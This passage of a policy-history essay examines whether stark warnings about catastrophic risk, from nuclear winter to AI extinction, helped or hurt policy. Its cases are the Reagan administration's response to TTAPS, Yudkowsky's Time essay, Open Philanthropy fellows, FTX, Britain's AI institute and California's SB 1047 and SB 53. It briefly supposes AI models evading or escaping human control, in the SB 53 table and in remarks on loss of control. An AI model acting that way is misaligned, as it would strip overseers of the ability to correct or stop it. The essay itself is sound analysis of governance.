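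Officials were less hostile to the science than these quarrels suggest. In August 1983, two months before the *Parade* article, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, finished an internal study of the same question. They found that a large war could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. They described their results as in "qualitative accord" with the TTAPS draft, already circulating privately, according to the National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). The Pentagon had also agreed to pay for a National Academy of Sciences study. Archive footage in a Retro Report documentary shows President Reagan saying in February 1985 that many reputable scientists thought nobody would win such a war.

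Congress had already ordered the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to report by March 1985 on what the findings meant for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Weinberger (1985) accepted that severe cooling was possible but emphasised the uncertainties. One new study for his department had found that wildfires would produce 30 to 300 times less smoke than TTAPS assumed. He concluded that existing policy was sound. He argued that deterring war was the best way to avoid a nuclear winter, that missile defences would help, and that newer weapons would start fewer fires because they were more accurate and less powerful. The administration had turned Sagan's finding into an argument for replacing old weapons, although he wanted far fewer weapons overall.

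Sagan told a House hearing that month that he would give the study a D, or perhaps a C minus if he was in a good mood. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, said he had heard no science from Sagan, only "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement". Perle also rejected Sagan's proposal for a joint American-Soviet research team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*.

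The government increased research funding from about $3.5 million in 1985 to $5.5 million in 1986, but officials told GAO that it was too early to change policy. The White House science office complained that the auditors gave the theory too much credit just by discussing its possible implications. In 1988, a study by several federal agencies projected "severe disruption" of food production and distribution, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

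Crutzen and Birks had given the same warning more quietly, which allows a rough comparison. Weinberger wrote that their work stirred some interest among scientists, and within two years it led to the Academy's study, which the Pentagon funded. The TTAPS publicity led to hearings, an audit and a report that Congress required by law. Neither the quieter warning nor the publicity changed nuclear strategy. The extinction claim did some harm because it went further than the argument behind it, and Sagan's prominence let opponents treat a theory with many contributors as one celebrity's opinion. But the administration accepted the finding and still kept its policy, so a more tactful messenger probably wouldn't have changed it.

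The later effects were mixed. In 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, mentioned Sagan to Reagan as a major influence on his thinking about nuclear weapons. But supporters of missile defence had founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 and pressed journalists to balance critical stories with favourable ones. The institute later did the same with climate change. The end of the Cold War is enough to explain why interest in nuclear winter fell at that time, without blaming Sagan. Scientists resumed studying it in the 2000s, but Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a university laboratory that does defence research, found that government interest had stayed low.

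Congress asked for a new study of the environmental effects of nuclear war in 2021. The National Academies published it in June 2025 and found too many uncertainties to say how bad the effects would be. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that university scientists and weapons laboratories still disagree, and that laboratory scientists call the university scientists "the nuclear winter community". Ross blames the disagreement more on the laboratories' interest in new weapons than on anything Sagan said. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

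### A joke in the White House briefing room

On 29 March 2023, *Time* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. He said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

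The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents with President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records the exchange, and *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023) identifies Doocy as the questioner. He began with the letter and asked whether the government would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre cited principles from the previous October and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this didn't sound good.

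Reporters and Jean-Pierre laughed, and she told Doocy that his delivery was "quite something". She then referred again to the comprehensive process. When he asked whether Biden worried about AI becoming self-aware, she said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and she ended by thanking him for the drama.

This is very close to what Taylor feared when he said policymakers need protection from looking "too sci-fi". An official who watched the briefing might well have decided not to repeat Yudkowsky's words. But Jean-Pierre had given the same answer about the milder letter a minute earlier, without the laughter. She would have had nothing to announce whatever the wording, and Doocy was also trying to get a laugh.

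Despite the joke, the government took up the subject that autumn. Biden ordered developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests, and Vice President Kamala Harris said in London that AI could "endanger the very existence of humanity". ChatGPT and the May statement by AI scientists and executives are likelier causes than the essay, which may have contributed nothing. If the essay did harm, it was probably because of the remedy it proposed. A politician can mention the risk of extinction without endorsing much, but anyone who cites Yudkowsky has to be ready for a question about airstrikes.

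### Donors and advisers in Washington

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress away from present harms and towards rules that suited leading AI companies with ties to the same network.

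Good Ventures' grant page, *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022), gives the cost of one year's fellows as $2,869,940, and the grantmaker had openly invited applications, so Fortune's (2023) description of the funding as covert wasn't quite accurate. But the grant page is little help to a voter or lobbyist who meets an adviser in a senator's office and doesn't know who pays the adviser.

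The Horizon Institute, which placed many of the fellows, said that its programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it didn't screen applicants for their views. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. His objection would apply even to a fellow who never mentioned extinction. In some ways it is more damaging to an adviser who uses moderated framing, because reporters who discover the donor's real concern can present the milder arguments as a disguise.

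Two months later, in December 2023, the dispute reached the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration was setting up an AI Safety Institute there, and the agency planned to fund research at RAND. RAND had taken large grants from Open Philanthropy, and its president, Jason Matheny, had sat on Horizon's advisory board. Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to ask how the agency had chosen RAND and whether other researchers could compete for the money. They also complained that AI safety researchers often cited one another and that much of their work hadn't been through proper review.

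This letter is better evidence of strained relations than laughter at a briefing, because its signers oversaw the agency and came from both parties. They complained about procedure and the quality of evidence. An open competition and published, reviewed studies might have addressed those complaints, but gentler language wouldn't have addressed either.

Industry lobbying also grew. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. It also reports that Ted Lieu, the first sitting legislator to sign a statement on extinction risk from AI, had once said that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and no longer accepted that Congress had to crack down. He said that people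 should perhaps be scared of advanced models, but he wanted to hear exactly which danger a law would prevent before legislating.

Lobbyists may have influenced Lieu, but his explanation makes sense without them. He had listened to the warning for a year and didn't find it ridiculous, but he still couldn't turn it into a bill. An advocate could meet his objection by making the warning more explicit, describing exactly how people might lose control of a system and which test would detect the problem in time.

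### Pandemic lobbying after FTX

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX comes closest to separating the messenger's effect from the message's. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors. His brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied Congress for tens of billions of dollars to prevent another pandemic. Because people were still dying of Covid-19, the group could ask for vaccines and early warning systems without needing to talk about extinction. That framing was about as familiar as any this field has had.

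In 2022, a political committee funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn, a specialist in catastrophic risks who was running for Congress in Oregon. Flynn lost the Democratic primary after a campaign in which the source of the money became an issue.

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Gabe Bankman-Fried stepped down, the lobbying group lost its main source of funds, and politicians hurried to give away the donations they had received from the family. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

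The scandal only partly explains why the tens of billions never came. Congress had been losing interest for months. In March 2022, House leaders dropped about $15 billion in Covid-19 money from a spending bill because members couldn't agree on how to pay for it. The government also continued to act on pandemic risk after the scandal. On 23 December, six weeks after the bankruptcy, Biden signed the defence act that required the assessment of global catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Six days later, he signed a law creating a White House office for pandemic preparedness. Both measures had senior sponsors in both parties and didn't depend on one donor's reputation.

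Association with FTX did lasting damage to causes such as AI safety. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, Castro introduced concern about extinction by mentioning "disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". Castro also noted that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement, had received millions from FTX. These links have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but they give a minister's adviser who wants to block a proposal enough reason to do so.

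### Britain's institute, from "Safety" to "Security"

In March 2023, the British government published a policy paper on AI that called specific rules for models like ChatGPT "premature". Within eight months it had held the first international summit on AI safety and set up the first government institute to test advanced models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history from GovAI, traces the change partly to that spring's open letters. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed existential risk and suggested that Britain lead a summit. Sunak announced one the next month.

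Explicit warnings therefore came just before a government took more action. But Sunak had other motives. He wanted economic growth and had many contacts in Silicon Valley. The summit also gave a medium-sized country a leading role, which Castro thought was the main attraction.

The UK government worded its plans for the summit that autumn more carefully than its critics noticed. The plans covered misuse and loss of control but never mentioned existential risk, as the forum post *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* noted with disappointment. Yet a researcher at Oxford was already complaining that the summit was "primarily concerned with existential risks", and Politico had published an article on how "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans. Leaving the phrase out didn't protect the government, because critics were judging it by its advisers and guests.

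The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, spoke of "an existential problem" in her opening remarks, while Sunak noted that some experts thought the worst would never happen. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, quotes the delegates' conclusion that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and didn't present an existential risk. China, the United States and the European Union all endorsed the closing declaration, which mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm", so at least in this case strong words didn't prevent cooperation between rivals.

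Relations with civil society suffered more. Most of the organisations that came to London for the summit weren't on the guest list and met at the British Library instead. Harris put their case in a speech at the American embassy. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Castro complained that the same speech endorsed existential risk without caveats. Harris had used the word in both senses, which may work better for a politician than following either side's advice.

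Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the most powerful models. Peter Kyle had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" for refusing to rush, but he did not rush the rules either after becoming technology secretary. He said the companies were outspending the whole British state on innovation and ministers should act with "a bit of sense of humility". Ritchie and colleagues suggest the government feared losing investment, especially from the United States.

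In February 2025, days after the UK and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, explains the change as an effort to fit in with the new American administration, which soon renamed its own institute. Vice President Vance had told the summit that he hadn't come to discuss AI safety.

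Work on extreme risks has fared better than work on bias under the British institute's new name. Rachovitsa found that the phrases "societal impacts", "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" were missing from the institute's public material. These phrases reflect the concerns of critics who thought Bletchley had paid too little attention to present harms, so their absence does not suggest a backlash against talk of extinction. Rachovitsa writes that the institute now works only on security, which goes too far, since in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

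The change still had a downside. The other members of the international network of institutes rejected a British and American proposal to rename the network too, and the United States stayed out of two of its joint testing exercises. According to securitisation theory, governments cooperate less once they treat a danger as a security matter. In this case, though, the American government had already turned away from cooperation when the British chose a word to suit the Americans.

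### Two California bills

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener about catastrophes from advanced AI. A year later Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which had the word "transparency" in its title. Wiener had changed much more than the wording between the two bills, so the signing is not clear evidence that moderated framing works.

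| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | "Critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | "Catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes that include a model evading control |
| Before release | Developers write a safety plan, and may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers publish a safety plan and a report on the model |
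| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| After an incident | Report it to the state | Report it to the state |
| Penalties | The attorney general can sue, with some fines tied to the cost of training | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53, the law that passed, refers to loss of control at least as plainly as the vetoed SB 1047 did. It leaves out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown duty and ban on unreasonably risky releases, which could have stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do. SB 53 mostly requires companies to tell the public and the state what they are doing.

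Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 doesn't fully explain why he vetoed it and later signed SB 53. In his veto message, he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 also singles out models by the computing power used to train them, and its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

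Opposition from industry probably explains more. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, and Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress joined them. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only lukewarm support after Wiener amended it, but endorsed SB 53. After the veto, Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 contained all three, so he could sign it as his own experts' idea.

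The change of title may have helped a little, but nobody can tell how much, because Newsom was never offered the old bill under the new name or the new bill with Wiener's original speeches. SB 53 resembles Idaho's law on pretrial software, whose sponsor won unanimous support partly by giving up the most demanding requirement. The year Wiener spent arguing for SB 1047 may also have helped, by making the weaker bill look reasonable.

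### Late 2026

Dean Ball reported from the 2026 summit in Delhi that people there thought it impolite to talk about AGI. This is the clearest case of a word causing harm by itself, because his listeners weren't reacting to a scandal or a costly bill. Nuclear winter is a partial case, because Ehrlich's claim about extinction invited criticism that more careful wording would have prevented. In Britain and California, wording seems to have made little difference compared with elections, investment and the contents of the bills.

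The messenger mattered even in Delhi, because people heard AGI as an American ambition. An adviser from Nairobi or Jakarta might have used the term without causing offence. Ball was also giving his impression of a crowd, and the people he met may have been reacting to American policy that winter as much as to the term. In any case, an advocate can easily leave out the acronym and describe a system that does most of what people can do.

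In the United States, politicians who worry about AI have had a more direct reason to keep quiet, which is the threat of campaign spending against them. *The Influence Machine*, a blog post that relies partly on anonymous contacts in Washington, reports that an industry-funded political network chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favours AI safety rules, as its main target when he ran for Congress. One of the network's committees spent more than $4.4 million against him. Its advertisements attacked his past job at the software company Palantir and the government's use of Palantir's products in deportations, which suggests that the network did not expect voters to find AI safety ridiculous. Colleagues of Bores who avoid the subject may fear similar spending more than they fear sounding foolish.

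President Donald Trump's position on AI has shifted quickly. On 14 September 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early November he was telling reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

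Researchers were using much the same words in October as in September, so their framing can't explain the change. The Hugging Face incident had happened over the summer, and the midterm elections were approaching, but no public record shows whether Trump changed his mind or, if he did, why. He put an intelligence chief in charge and made his tolerance for rules depend on China, so a researcher who wants the new force's attention will probably get further by talking about espionage and sabotage than about the fate of humanity. But raising those threats could easily lead to more secrecy and a faster race.
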